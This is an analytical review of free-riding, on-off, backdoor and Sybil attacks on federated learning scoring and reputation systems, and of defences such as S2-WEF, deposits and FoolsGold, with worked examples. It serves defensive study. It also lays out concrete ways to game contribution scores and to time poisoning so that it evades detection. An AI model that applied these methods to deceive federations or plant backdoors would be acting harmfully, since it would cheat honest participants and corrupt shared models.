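The easiest way to cheat is to overstate the amount of data. Suppose ten clients hold 600 examples each and one of them reports 6,000. Its weight under FedAvg rises from 10% to 6,000/11,400, or 53%. If the server uses data size as the score, the false count raises the score directly. It also raises cosine scores, which favour clients with a large weight in the average. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) gives every client equal weight because reported counts are hard to verify. Equal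 weights remove the benefit of lying, but a client that really has ten times as much data gets no extra weight.

A client can also pad its dataset by rotating, rescaling and cropping its own pictures and counting the copies as new examples. Xu and colleagues compared their own attack with simple cheats, including padding. Padding is a borderline case, since many people train on altered copies for honest reasons. In one of the tests, it produced a more accurate shared model than honest training did.

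A client can also raise its cosine score by enlarging its update. Doubling the update pulls the average towards it, which reduces the angle between the two. This fails if the server first rescales all updates to the same length, as FLTrust does. On a validation test, a larger update may improve the model further or overshoot.

The most useful simple cheat is to copy the combined change that all the clients made in the last round. The client computes this by subtracting the previous shared model from the current one, and usually adds a little random noise so that several free-riders don't send identical updates. This takes no data or training. Since training tends to continue in roughly the same direction from one round to the next, the copy agrees well with the new average and earns a high cosine score. It can also pass a validation test, as long as another step in the old direction still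 improves the model. RFFL caught free-riders in its own tests, but those clients sent random numbers. Nakamura cites earlier work in which RFFL was ineffective against copied changes.

### Predicting the next update

The shared model's change from the last round is slightly out of date. In ACE, an attack designed by Xu and colleagues, a client estimates how the next change will differ from the last one and sends the predicted change as its own update. The client only has to store the last few shared models, normally three, and doesn't need to know the other clients' data or the server's validation set.

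If $g_{t-1} = w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the last change in the shared model, the prediction is

$$\hat{g}_t = g_{t-1} - H_t\, g_{t-1}$$

where $H_t$ is a matrix of approximate second derivatives. Clients train by following the slope of the model's error, and $H_t$ describes how that slope changes as the parameters move.

Suppose a model has two parameters that both start 10 away from their best values. Each round closes half of the remaining distance for the first parameter and a tenth for the second, so the first three changes are (5, 1), (2.5, 0.9) and (1.25, 0.81). After two rounds, a client that copies the latest change would send (2.5, 0.9), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the next change. An ACE client calculates from the first two changes that the first parameter's change halved and the second's fell by a tenth. It applies the same reductions again and sends (1.25, 0.81), which matches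 the next change exactly.

In a real model, $H_t$ has far too many entries to calculate, so the client uses L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates the product $H_t\, g_{t-1}$ from the recent models without building the matrix. The estimate is sometimes badly wrong, so if the correction is larger than the last change, the client discards the prediction and either copies the last change or trains normally. In one test with CFFL and clients of unequal size, removing this check cut the cheating client's share of the total score from 0.106 to 0.053 and left that client in last place.

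A cosine score rewards resemblance to the average by definition, and the other scores reward it less directly. The average includes updates from clients with better data, so a model updated with a good prediction of it will usually test better than one trained on the cheating client's own poor data. Leave-one-out and Shapley scores can rise for the same reason. If the server has a validation set, the client can also predict two rounds ahead to imitate longer training.

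Xu and colleagues prove two results about a cheat that multiplies its prediction by a factor $c$ when the server uses cosine scores. With any $c$ above 1, the update agrees with the average at least as well as before. If the server takes a weighted average, a large enough $c$ lets the cheat score at least as high as any other client it chooses. Suppose an honest client sends (1, 0), a cheat sends (0, 1), and both have equal weight. The average is (0.5, 0.5), and each client scores 0.71. If the cheat triples its update, the average becomes (0.5, 1.5), and the cheat scores 0.95 while the honest client scores 0.32.

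The proofs don't assume that the prediction is accurate, so a harmful update would gain in the same way. But the server can cancel the effect by rescaling. RFFL's published design includes that step. In one test, however, raising $c$ from 1 to 2.5 still increased the cheating client's share under RFFL from 0.192 to 0.207, so Xu and colleagues apparently tested a version without it.

### How well the prediction works

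In most of the tests, Xu and colleagues had one of ten clients cheat, choosing the client that had scored lowest when everyone was honest. They used three image datasets, each divided in three ways, and trained for 60 rounds. The five scores were FedSV, leave-one-out, CFFL, RFFL and GDR, which estimates Shapley values from cosine similarities.

They also varied the number of clients in tests with CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows the client's share of the total score when it was honest and when it used ACE.

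| Score and division of data | 10 clients | 20 clients | 50 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFFL, even | 0.099 → 0.105 | 0.050 → 0.053 | 0.020 → 0.023 |
| CFFL, unequal amounts | 0.086 → 0.106 | 0.043 → 0.056 | 0.016 → 0.024 |
| CFFL, unequal numbers of classes | 0.079 → 0.115 | 0.040 → 0.058 | 0.016 → 0.024 |
| RFFL, even | 0.096 → 0.192 | 0.048 → 0.124 | 0.018 → 0.060 |
| RFFL, unequal amounts | 0.045 → 0.196 | 0.021 → 0.125 | 0.007 → 0.064 |
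| RFFL, unequal numbers of classes | 0.096 → 0.189 | 0.045 → 0.123 | 0.017 → 0.064 |
| *Equal share, for comparison* | *0.100* | *0.050* | *0.020* |

The cheating client went from last place to first in 14 of the 18 settings, to second in three and to fourth in one. Some of these jumps required only a small gain in share. With CFFL, evenly divided data and ten clients, every client's share was close to 0.100, so a gain of 0.006 was enough to move from last to first. The gains were much larger under RFFL. With 50 clients and unequal amounts of data, the cheating client's share rose from 0.007 to 0.064, more than three times an equal share.

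FedSV was harder to game when clients held different numbers of classes, and the cheating client rose only from tenth place to fifth. This may be because a copy of the average adds little to a group that already contains the clients it imitates.

ACE also takes less time than real training. For the CIFAR-10 model, the prediction took 0.004 seconds per round, compared with 1.10 seconds for training. The advantage was smaller in other settings, but ACE was always at least seven times faster.

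Xu and colleagues then tried to identify the cheating client with five defences, including Multi-Krum and FoolsGold. They gave the server the number of cheating clients, which was exactly one out of ten, so a random guess would be right in 10% of rounds. The best defence identified the cheating client in two of 60 rounds (3.3%), and the others did so once or never.

It makes sense that most of the defences did worse than guessing. They look for updates that are far from the rest, and a prediction of the average lies near the middle, so they are more likely to flag an honest client. FoolsGold instead looks for clients whose updates are too alike. This test had only one cheat, so there was no matching cheat for FoolsGold to detect, and the result gives little evidence of how it would handle several clients that all send the same prediction.

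### Who loses

ACE does little harm to the shared model. Xu and colleagues report that it lowers accuracy by no more than about 1% compared with the best result under any of the attacks or none. That is roughly right, though a few gaps in their figures are wider. For example, with CFFL and evenly divided CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was 70.4% with ACE, 71.8% with honest clients and 73.1% with padding. In other settings, ACE improved the model. With CFFL and clients that held different numbers of handwritten digit classes, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 83.2% because the prediction replaced an update trained on poor data.

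If 50 clients divided $1,000 according to the RFFL scores above, the cheating client would receive $64 instead of $7, and the others would lose about 6% of their pay on average. Xu and colleagues warn that clients with good data may then leave, which would harm the model after all.

The attack also depends on other clients training on their own data. If every client sent a prediction instead, the model would keep moving in its previous direction without learning from anyone's data. Xu and colleagues tested up to 30% of clients using ACE at once, and those clients' combined share of the score under RFFL was still higher than it would have been with honest updates.

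A score based on cosine similarity can reward a client for matching the other clients' updates even when it has no useful data. If the client simply predicts their update from past global models, its submission contains only information the server could have worked out from those same models.

### Tuning an update to the test

Pejo and colleagues then attacked leave-one-out and GTG-Shapley, the two scores in their study that test models on validation data. In their "self improvement" attack, a client sees the server's entire validation set and every other client's update before it sends its own. It then adjusts its update step by step to maximize its score. They tested the attack with five clients and census income data. In the third round of training with IID data, it roughly tripled the client's leave-one-out score and doubled its GTG-Shapley score.

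Few clients would have so much information, although one that hosted the server might. The attack also tends to improve the model, and Pejo and colleagues argue that the client "does deserve the elevated score", since it has sent a better update by the agreed measure. That is fair if the validation set represents the real task well. But an update tuned to particular test examples may help less on new ones, and the server would need separate data to check.

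A second attack lowers a chosen rival's score. It required only 1–3% of the validation set, but the attacker's own score fell further than the rival's. Repeating the attack over many rounds also increased the model's errors, which a server would detect.

### Detecting copied updates

A server can look for signs that a client did no training. Nakamura builds on an earlier defence in which each client submits a table of counts with its update. After each step of local training, the client adds one to the count for every parameter in the model's second-to-last layer that changed by more than the average. Real training produces a range of counts. A client that invents only a finished update has a single change to examine, so each of its counts is either zero or the maximum.

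The earlier defence added up each client's counts over all rounds and compared the totals. This works for clients that never train. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes such "anonymous" free-riders from "selfish" ones, which have data and computing power but withhold them. A selfish free-rider can train honestly for a while and then stop. Nakamura found that two honest rounds at the start were often enough to defeat the earlier defence, because the old counts masked the new ones in the totals. In a test with IID handwritten digits, where 30% of clients began sending noisy copies in the third round, the defence had an F1 score of 0.20. When the server used only the current round's counts, the score rose to 0.93. Against exact copies, the score was 0.20 with either method.

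In Nakamura's own method, S2-WEF, the server uses its full record of past shared models to calculate the counts that a copying client would submit, then checks which clients' counts look similar. It also compares the clients with each other to catch those that send random numbers. If the two measures together divide the clients into two clear groups, the server rejects the more unusual group if at least half of its members exceed the limit on either measure.

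The main experiments used ten clients, one of which started free-riding in the third round. They covered four datasets, with both IID and non-IID data, and five ways of faking an update. One of the five was new and built up the copied change in small, noisy steps to produce more realistic counts. The mean F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 settings. In the other setting, which used non-IID census data, it was 0.86 because an honest client's counts happened to resemble the copy in one run.

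S2-WEF raised false alarms more often when there were no free-riders. It flagged 9–10% of honest clients, or about one per ten-client round, compared with 0.6% in one of the tests with a free-rider. This is possibly because the limit for one of its two measures is just below the highest value in the round, so at least one client always exceeds it. A reputation system that used these flags would steadily penalise honest clients in a federation without free-riders.

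Nakamura didn't test ACE. The approach might extend to it, because a server could compute ACE's prediction from its own past models just as it computes a copy. But a cheating client could vary the noise or the number of models it uses. A more basic weakness is that the client supplies the counts. A selfish free-rider could study the counts from its honest rounds and learn to invent realistic ones. Nakamura suggests choosing the layer at random, so that a cheating client would have to prepare counts for many layers and might find it less work to train.

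A proof of training would be stronger evidence. It is a record that lets someone else check that an update came from running the agreed training steps on a particular dataset. An audit could serve the same purpose by having the client repeat a past round under supervision. Copying and ACE should fail either check, because no training produced those updates. But a client could pass after training on mislabelled pictures, or on a thousand copies of the same one, so passing doesn't show that its data were useful. Both checks also require extra computation, and an audit may expose private data.

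### Can payments make honesty the best choice?

If the server can't detect every cheat, it could try to make cheating unprofitable, for example with an auction. In the system by Fei and colleagues, each selected client receives the price it asked for, so it has a reason to ask for more than its costs. The system also ties reputation to value for money, but this restrains greedy clients only as far as the Shapley value reflects useful data, and the ACE attack raised Shapley scores too.

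Wang and Zhao use contracts with deposits. Each participant declares what kind of data and equipment it has, and accepts a contract designed for that type. Its gain is

$$U = R\,q - \lambda S\,(1-q) - c$$

where $R$ is the reward, $S$ the deposit, $\lambda$ the share of the deposit at risk and $c$ the cost of doing the work. The value $q$ is 1 if the participant breaks no rules and falls towards 0 for serious violations. Wang and Zhao require the contracts to be such that each participant gains most by declaring its type truthfully.

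The deposit deters cheating only if the server notices it. Suppose the reward is 10, the amount at risk is 10 and honest work costs 4. An honest client gains 6. A cheat that does no work gains 10 if it is not caught, and loses 10 if the server catches it and sets $q$ to 0. Cheating therefore pays less than honest work only if the chance of being caught is above 20%. The defences against ACE caught it in at most 3.3% of rounds.

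A larger deposit wouldn't necessarily help. In the ACE tests, Multi-Krum flagged one of the ten clients in every round, but that client was the cheat in only one of 60 rounds. The other 59 flags went to the nine honest clients, so each of them was flagged in about 11% of rounds on average. With that detector, raising the deposit would cost honest clients more than the cheat.

*A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that its rewards make honesty an equilibrium, meaning that no client can gain by switching to cheating while the others stay honest. A client's reward in each round is $\eta\, r\, \alpha$, where $r$ is its reputation, $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between its update and the sum of all updates, and $\eta$ sets the general level of pay. Let $r_C$ be the reputation of a client that cooperates, $r_D$ the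 reputation of one that cheats, and $\varepsilon$ the cost that cheating saves. Honesty pays better if

$$\eta > \frac{\varepsilon}{(r_C - r_D)\,\alpha}$$

If cheating saves 1 unit, $\alpha$ is 0.8, and the honest client's reputation is 0.9 and the cheat's is 0.4, then $\eta$ must be above 2.5 to deter cheating. If the cheat's reputation is 0.85, $\eta$ must be above 25, which the organisers may be unable to afford. If the cheat's reputation is as good as the honest client's, no level of pay is high enough.

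The paper's proof sketch covers only two strategies, full training and low-effort faking. It relies on the assumptions that faking lowers a client's reputation and that $\alpha$ is the same for both strategies. ACE undermines both. Half of the reputation score depends on $\alpha$, and the rest on regular participation and updates of steady size, so a client that sends a good prediction in every round could do well on all three. Suppose such a client has a reputation of 0.9 and an $\alpha$ of 0.9, while an honest client with unusual data has 0.8 and 0.7. The cheat earns $0.81\eta$ and the honest client $0.56\eta$, so raising the pay makes cheating more attractive.

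A client can also cheat in the final round without lowering the reputation that determines its pay, because that reputation comes from earlier rounds. If clients know which round is the last, the only remaining penalty is a lower $\alpha$, which a client can avoid by imitating the average.

The framework separated honest clients from lazy ones in simulations. Some lazy clients did only 20% of their training steps, some skipped half the rounds, and others became lazy after an honest start or coordinated their laziness in small groups. Honest clients kept reputations above 0.85, while clients that were lazy throughout fell below 0.3 by round 100. None of the four strategies involved copying or predicting the shared model's changes. But when the researchers raised the weight of $\alpha$ in the reputation from 0.5 to 0.7, accuracy fell by 2.3%. They attribute the drop to colluding clients that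 mimicked the global update.

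## Can a client build up trust and then attack?

A client can earn a good reputation through honest work and then use it to poison the model, which is called an on-off attack. Wu and Konstantinidis explain that reputation systems often treat occasional misconduct as a temporary error, so a client that behaves well most of the time can keep attacking. The problem is older than federated learning. Sun, Han and colleagues simulated attacks on the trust scores that devices in ad hoc networks give each other (*A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, 2006).

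The attack takes three forms. In a betrayal, a trusted client suddenly turns malicious, perhaps for only one round. In regular alternation, the client repeats a cycle of $n$ good and $m$ bad actions, which Wu and Konstantinidis write as $n$G-$m$B. For example, a 5G-3B attack repeats five honest rounds followed by three malicious ones. In a mild attack, the client poisons every update, but too weakly for the server to flag any of them.

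### How often can an alternating attacker strike?

Suppose the server gives an honest update a round score of 0.8 and an attack a score of 0, and excludes clients with a reputation below 0.5. If a client attacks in a share $f$ of rounds, its average round score is $0.8(1-f)$. A plain moving average settles around the average of the scores it receives, so the client stays at 0.5 or above, on average, if

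$$0.8(1-f) \ge 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad f \le 0.375$$

The client can therefore attack in three rounds out of eight. This limit doesn't depend on the weight given to the past, so a longer memory wouldn't lower it.

The usual reply is to make reputation slow to gain and quick to lose. *Investigating the Influence of Special On–Off Attacks*, a study of networks that detect intruders, describes this as the defence against betrayal: a few bad actions should undo a long period of good ones. Suppose the reputation $r$ moves 5% of the way towards 0.8 after an honest round, and 20% of the way towards 0 after an attack. At $r = 0.5$, an honest round adds 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 and an attack subtracts 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. The gains and losses balance when

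$$0.015(1-f) = 0.10 f, \quad \text{or} \quad f = \frac{0.015}{0.115} \approx 0.13$$

The limit falls from 37.5% to 13%, or about one round in eight.

These limits apply to the average reputation, which dips after each attack. A client whose reputation must never fall below 0.5 has to attack less often. Under the harsher rule, it needs 11 honest rounds between attacks, compared with two under a plain moving average that also moves by 5%. The calculation also assumes that the server recognises every attack. If it recognises only half and gives the others a score of 0.8, both limits double, to 75% and 26%.

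By the same reasoning, some published rules are lenient. Under the rule in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, a good round more than makes up for a bad one, so a client could spoil 53% of its rounds without any lasting decline in its reputation. With a recovery factor of 1.02 instead of 1.2, the limit would be 11%. With FLARE's fixed steps of 0.05 up and 0.15 down, it would be 25%, slightly below the 30% attack rate of the alternating clients in FLARE's tests.

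### What the harsher rule costs honest clients

An honest client also gets bad scores when the server misjudges its updates. The table shows the average reputation of a client that normally scores 0.8 but sometimes gets 0 by mistake.

| Share of rounds wrongly scored 0 | Plain moving average | Harsher rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 15% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
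| 25% | 0.60 | 0.34 |

Several filters in Bouchiha and Blanc's backdoor tests wrongly rejected about a quarter of honest updates. With that error rate and a threshold of 0.5, the plain rule would usually keep an honest client and the harsher rule would remove it. An attacker that attacks in 10% of rounds has the same reputation as an honest client that the server misjudges in 10% of rounds, so neither rule can tell them apart.

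Noisy updates can lower an honest client's reputation even if none of them scores 0. Suppose the client's scores alternate between 0.4 and 0.8, and the server applies the 20% step whenever a score is below the client's current reputation. The client's reputation settles around 0.48, although its average score is 0.60. Clients with little data are especially at risk because their updates tend to vary more from round to round.

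*Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (Chae, DiPippo and Sun, 2015) studies this problem in wireless sensor networks. It shows that attackers could exploit existing "redemption" schemes, which let a device win back lost trust, and proposes one meant to distinguish temporary errors from disguised attacks.

### Simulations of clients that turn bad

Kang and colleagues simulated a worker that performed well in six tasks to raise its reputation. It then worked for 30 task publishers, training on poisoned or unreliable data with a probability of 0.8. Without a defence, its reputation would have continued to rise. Under their weighted scheme, its reputation at first fell more sharply than under plain subjective logic or a simpler score based on the difference between good and bad events. They attribute this sharper fall to the scheme's weights for frequency, recency and effect. After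 12 iterations, however, the simpler score was falling faster than the weighted one.

A worker that misbehaves four times out of five is fairly easy to catch, since that is far above either limit calculated earlier. Six good tasks is also a short honest period. With plain counts of good and bad events, a worker that behaves honestly for longer can make proportionally more attacks before its score falls to a given level. After six good tasks and $n$ more at this rate of misbehaviour, the worker has about $6 + 0.2n$ good results out of $6 + n$, and its success rate falls below half after ten of these later tasks. If it had started with 60 good tasks, this would take 100 of them.

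A moving average limits how much trust a client can build up. A client with a reputation of 0.8 that attacks in every round falls below 0.5 after ten attacks with a 5% step and after three with a 20% step, however long it was honest before.

A client's reputation can fall slowly after it turns malicious. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) tested a peer that turned malicious at epoch 100. Its reputation dropped quickly at first but reached the usual level of malicious peers only around epoch 260. Another peer turned honest at epoch 100, and its reputation took until about epoch 360 to match that of the honest peers.

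The main reputation test in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, the sensor-network design from January 2026, had 50 clients, 20% of which began sending reversed updates in round 10. The attackers' reputations fell below 0.3 by round 30, while honest clients' reputations stayed above 0.85. Some attackers sent honest updates for a while around rounds 40 to 50, and their reputations partly recovered.

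The paper attributes this small recovery to its moving average, but a moving average alone would let reputations recover much faster. A better explanation may be that the server rarely selected these clients. It fills 14 of the 20 places in each round with the clients that have the highest reputations and draws the other six at random from the remaining 36. A distrusted client would take part in about one round in six, so ten rounds of good behaviour would usually give it only one or two new scores.

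The paper also acknowledges that an attacker who knows the scoring formula could design harmful updates that still score well. It doesn't test backdoors or explain how the server can score individual updates that its secure aggregation is supposed to hide.

### Attacks aimed at defences with a memory

If the server judges each round separately, an attacker can shift its update by about as much as honest updates normally vary, and the server can't distinguish the shift from noise. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) explains that defences therefore need information from earlier rounds. Averaging a client's updates over many rounds reduces the noise, so an attacker has to make smaller shifts to avoid detection.

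However, that history becomes unreliable when clients switch between honest and malicious behaviour. A switch needn't be deliberate, since a software update can introduce or fix a security flaw. Dorfman and colleagues compare methods that need a memory of about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, $T^{5/8}$ rounds or the whole run, where $T$ is the number of training rounds. For 10,000 rounds, the first two are about 100 and 316, ignoring constant factors.

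Their own method needs a memory of only about $\log T$ rounds on average. In theory, it learns almost as fast as the best methods for a fixed set of attackers if the set of malicious clients changes at most about $\sqrt{T}$ times. With $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, that allows about 100 changes, or 50 attacks that each start and stop. The result assumes that all clients have the same kind of data and that fewer than half are malicious in any round.

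*StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) models the contest between server and attacker as a repeated game in which neither sees the other's choices. In each round, the attacker chooses a strength $a$ between 0 and 1 and sends $(1-2a)$ times its honest update. It wants to increase the model's error, but loses points as the server trusts the attacker's clients less. The server tests each client's model on 1,000 examples of its own and sets the client's weight from the last five rounds of results.

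In tests on handwritten digits with ten clients, StratFL kept accuracy above 99% with up to seven attackers, while two median-like rules fell to 10% with five attackers. The server's assessment of which clients were malicious settled within ten rounds.

Twarakavi and Nadendla argue that existing defences fail because a covert attacker hides until the right moment, but their experiments don't test a long honest period. The attackers start at $a = 0.5$, which cancels the update entirely, so they never build up a good record. The attack is also hard to disguise. If $a$ is below 0.5, the update still points in the honest direction and only slows training, while any higher value reverses the update, which would immediately lower a cosine score.

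Other recent attacks are better suited to staying unnoticed. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) presents FedSA, which uses control theory to let attackers set how fast they poison the model, because poisoning too quickly makes detection more likely. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) summarises PoisonedFL, which keeps malicious updates consistent from round to round, so small pushes add up. A hundred pushes of 0.1 in the same direction move the model by 10, but in random directions they typically move it by about 1.

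The limits on alternating attacks don't apply to these methods. If every poisoned update scores 0.8, the attacker's reputation is as good as anyone's.

### Why one attack may be enough

General damage to the model tends to fade when the attacker stops, because honest clients retrain the model. A backdoor can last longer, because ordinary training data rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor.

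A good reputation also makes a backdoor easier to plant. Among ten clients with equal data and equal reputations, an attacker has to multiply its update by ten to apply it to the model in full. If its reputation were 0.1 and the others' 0.8, it would have to multiply the update by 73, which is much easier to notice.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) showed that one client could succeed in a single round. In its image test, 100 clients trained a model, ten per round, and one of them sent a greatly enlarged update that taught the model to label certain cars as birds. The backdoor's success rate immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while accuracy on ordinary pictures was unaffected. In a similar test on predicting words, even a weak backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds. An attacker could renew it every 21 rounds and so attack in less than 5% of its rounds, well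 below even the 13% limit.

The method works best late in training, when honest updates nearly cancel out, so the attacker loses little by training honestly until then. The backdoor also has little time to fade if training ends soon after the attack. *CRFL* (2021) proposes a defence against this kind of attack, in which several clients train honestly, attack together in one round and then return to honest training.

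More recent backdoors last longer, although the attackers usually needed more than one round to plant them:

- In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked over a window of 100 rounds. With no defence, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time for over 900 further rounds.
- In *DOPA* (2025), a single client planted a backdoor that remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds, even though the server discarded extreme values.
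- In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the server used the FLAME filter and removed the malicious clients after 400 rounds. The backdoor still worked more than 1,000 rounds later.
- In *BackFed* (2025), attackers replaced parts of two text models over 200 rounds. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% for the remaining 200 rounds of the test.

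Removing a client stops its attacks but doesn't repair the model, so a reputation that falls only after the damage is done may be of little use. However, *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually disappear, and that replacing the model near the end of training is less realistic.

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compared occasional attacks with continuous ones. Four agencies trained a model to recognise crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One agency relabelled events that happened in low light as normal. It then sent only the parts of its update that affected parameters that rarely changed, which honest clients were less likely to overwrite.

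| With FedAvg, averaged over five settings | Occasional attacks | Continuous attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of ordinary accuracy | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| Highest share of low-light events missed | 56.7% | 77.1% |
| Later rounds with at least 25% missed | 336 | 301 |

Occasional attacks were much harder to notice and, by the last measure, did slightly more lasting damage. Kaur and colleagues emphasise a setting in which the occasional backdoor took 250 rounds to fall below 25% for good, compared with 53 for the continuous one, but the continuous backdoor lasted longer in two of the other four settings. Some of the remaining errors may also be normal, because an honest model would miss events in the dark too. The server used no reputation scores, but a loss of 1.7% is within the ordinary variation between rounds and would be hard to detect with a validation test.

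### Limiting what trust can buy

One defense is to cap the size of every update, including those from trusted clients. The January 2026 framework shortens any update longer than twice the median. If 20 clients have equal weights, an attacker can move the model by at most a tenth of a typical update in one round. The attacker would have to repeat this over many rounds, which gives the reputation system a chance to detect it.

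Capping the length of updates isn't always enough. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* describes attackers that enlarge an update only as far as the server allows, and finds that a backdoor can still work well without fully replacing the model. In *STAIN-FL*, the malicious agency removed most of its update and multiplied the rest by only 1.5. It also held 38% of the clients' data, which gave it 38% of the weight under FedAvg. Limiting each client's share of the average would have reduced the agency's influence more directly, but also the benefit of its honest data.

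The server can also limit the privileges that come with a good reputation. In Wang and Zhao's method, a committee of clients helps validate and combine the updates. The method draws members from several levels of reputation and makes them wait before serving again. Within a level, a client's chance of selection is proportional to $r^\gamma$, where $r$ is its reputation and $\gamma$ is at most 1. If $\gamma = 0.5$, a client with four times the reputation of another in the same level is only twice as likely to be chosen.

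Another defense is to check trusted clients as strictly as new ones. Sheikhi and colleagues warn that an attacker may behave well to gain trust and then attack. Their method ignores any update that fails the current round's check, however good the client's record is. Bouchiha and Blanc's filters, including those that kept no reputations, caught most of the backdoor attackers that had been honest for 60 rounds.

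These checks have to continue throughout training. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) illustrates this with networks of AI agents that exchange answers. When the agents stopped updating their trust in each other after a warm-up period, an attacker could answer correctly during the warm-up and exploit its good score afterwards. Occasional random updates to the trust scores restored much of the protection.

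Finally, a penalty can remain after a client's score recovers, as with a forfeited deposit or a permanent count of suspicious rounds. Suppose a filter flags 97% of attacks and 5% of honest updates, and its errors are random. Over 1,000 rounds, an honest client would collect about 50 flags and a client that attacked in 5% of rounds about 96, a clear difference. But a client that attacked only once would collect about 51, so its record would look like an honest client's, and the server would have to stop that one update when it arrived.

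## What can one attacker do with many identities?

In a Sybil attack, one attacker takes part under many identities, known as Sybils, to gain more influence than a single client would have. If 20 honest clients have equal weights, each supplies 5% of the average. An attacker that joins them under 20 identities supplies half of it, even if the server caps the size and weight of every update. In whitewashing, an attacker instead uses identities one after another, dropping each when its record turns bad.

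### Why an open system can't rule it out

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argued that a large open system can't prevent one party from using many identities without a trusted authority to vouch that different identities belong to different parties. Without one, members can check an identity only by testing it themselves or relying on other members' word.

Two identities can prove that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same time limit. But if the puzzle is easy enough for the weakest honest device, an attacker with 100 times that device's computing power can solve 100 puzzles at once and hold 100 identities. If the system tests identities at different times, the attacker can hold any number of identities by using the same machine to solve one puzzle after another.

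Relying on existing members to vouch for newcomers has similar problems. Suppose a new identity needs $q$ members to vouch for it. An attacker that gets $q$ identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even a weak attacker can multiply its identities if honest members test newcomers at different times. It presents one identity to the first $q$ honest members, a second to the next $q$, and so on. With 1,000 honest members and $q = 10$, it ends up with 100 identities.

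Douceur concluded that a system without an authority would need members with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests of every identity, and more members vouching for each newcomer than there are faulty members. A large system can't realistically meet these conditions.

Most federated learning systems have a server that could act as the authority, but it would have to know who is behind each identity. Even a list of registered public keys, such as the one in Flower's stricter mode, doesn't show whether one organisation owns two of them. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring one identity per party, and that in practice someone has to check manually or in person. Checking 20 hospitals this way is manageable, but checking 20,000 sensors is expensive.

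### Two Sybils against ten honest clients

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed how few Sybils an attacker may need. Each of ten honest clients held the images of one handwritten digit. The attacker's clients held pictures of 1s labelled as 7s. After 3,000 rounds, the results were:

| | No attack | One malicious client | Two Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
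| 1s read correctly | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| 1s read as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Other digits read correctly | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Only one of the ten honest clients had any 1s to counter the two Sybils, so the Sybils had twice its influence on that digit. This is an extreme division of data, and if all ten clients had held 1s, the attacker would probably have needed many more Sybils. But the only clinic treating a rare disease is in much the same position as the client with the 1s.

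Multi-Krum can make matters worse because it favours updates that lie close together, as Sybils' updates do. Fung and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the exact number of Sybils, but it still failed once Sybils made up more than a third of the clients. With non-IID data, it removed honest clients instead of Sybils.

### How FoolsGold works

Fung and colleagues proposed a defence, FoolsGold, that treats close agreement as a sign of guilt. It assumes that honest clients have different data, while Sybils share a goal and therefore send similar updates. In each round, the server takes these steps:

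1. It adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far. A single update varies randomly because the client trains on a small sample of its data, but the sum shows the client's general direction.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of sums, based mainly on the parameters that most affect the model's output. Let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client.
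3. It corrects for honest clients that happen to resemble a Sybil. If client $j$ has a closer match than client $i$ does, so that $v_j > v_i$, the server multiplies $i$'s similarity to $j$ by $v_i / v_j$.
4. It subtracts each client's highest corrected similarity from 1, then divides all the results by the largest one. This gives each client a value $d_i$, and at least one client has a value of 1.
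5. It pushes these values towards 0 or 1 with the formula below, where $\kappa$ is a constant, and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.
6. It multiplies each client's latest update by the resulting weight and adds it to the model.

$$\text{weight}_i = \kappa \left( \ln \frac{d_i}{1 - d_i} + 0.5 \right)$$

For example, suppose A and B are Sybils with a similarity of 0.95. C is an honest client with a similarity of 0.60 to both, and D is an honest client with a similarity of 0 to everyone. With $\kappa = 1$, the weights are:

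| Client | Highest similarity | After correction | $d_i$ | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (Sybils) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without the correction in step 3, C would have a $d_i$ of 0.40 and a final weight of 0.09. Step 5 is important when there are many Sybils, because if 990 Sybils each kept a weight of 0.05, together they would count for about as much as 50 honest clients.

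FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 Sybils on ten honest clients. When Fung and colleagues removed step 5, the same attack succeeded. They also tested five Sybils on digits and photographs of faces, with data ranging from one class per client to an even mix of all classes. The attack never worked on more than 1% of its targets. FoolsGold doesn't require the server to guess the number of attackers, and extra Sybils give the server more evidence.

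Most of these tests compared only the current round's updates, so FoolsGold often worked without using updates from earlier rounds. Summing each client's updates across rounds helped when the Sybils' updates were more erratic. In one test, five Sybils trained on a single example at a time, and a fifth of their data was unpoisoned. The attack succeeded without this summing and failed with it.

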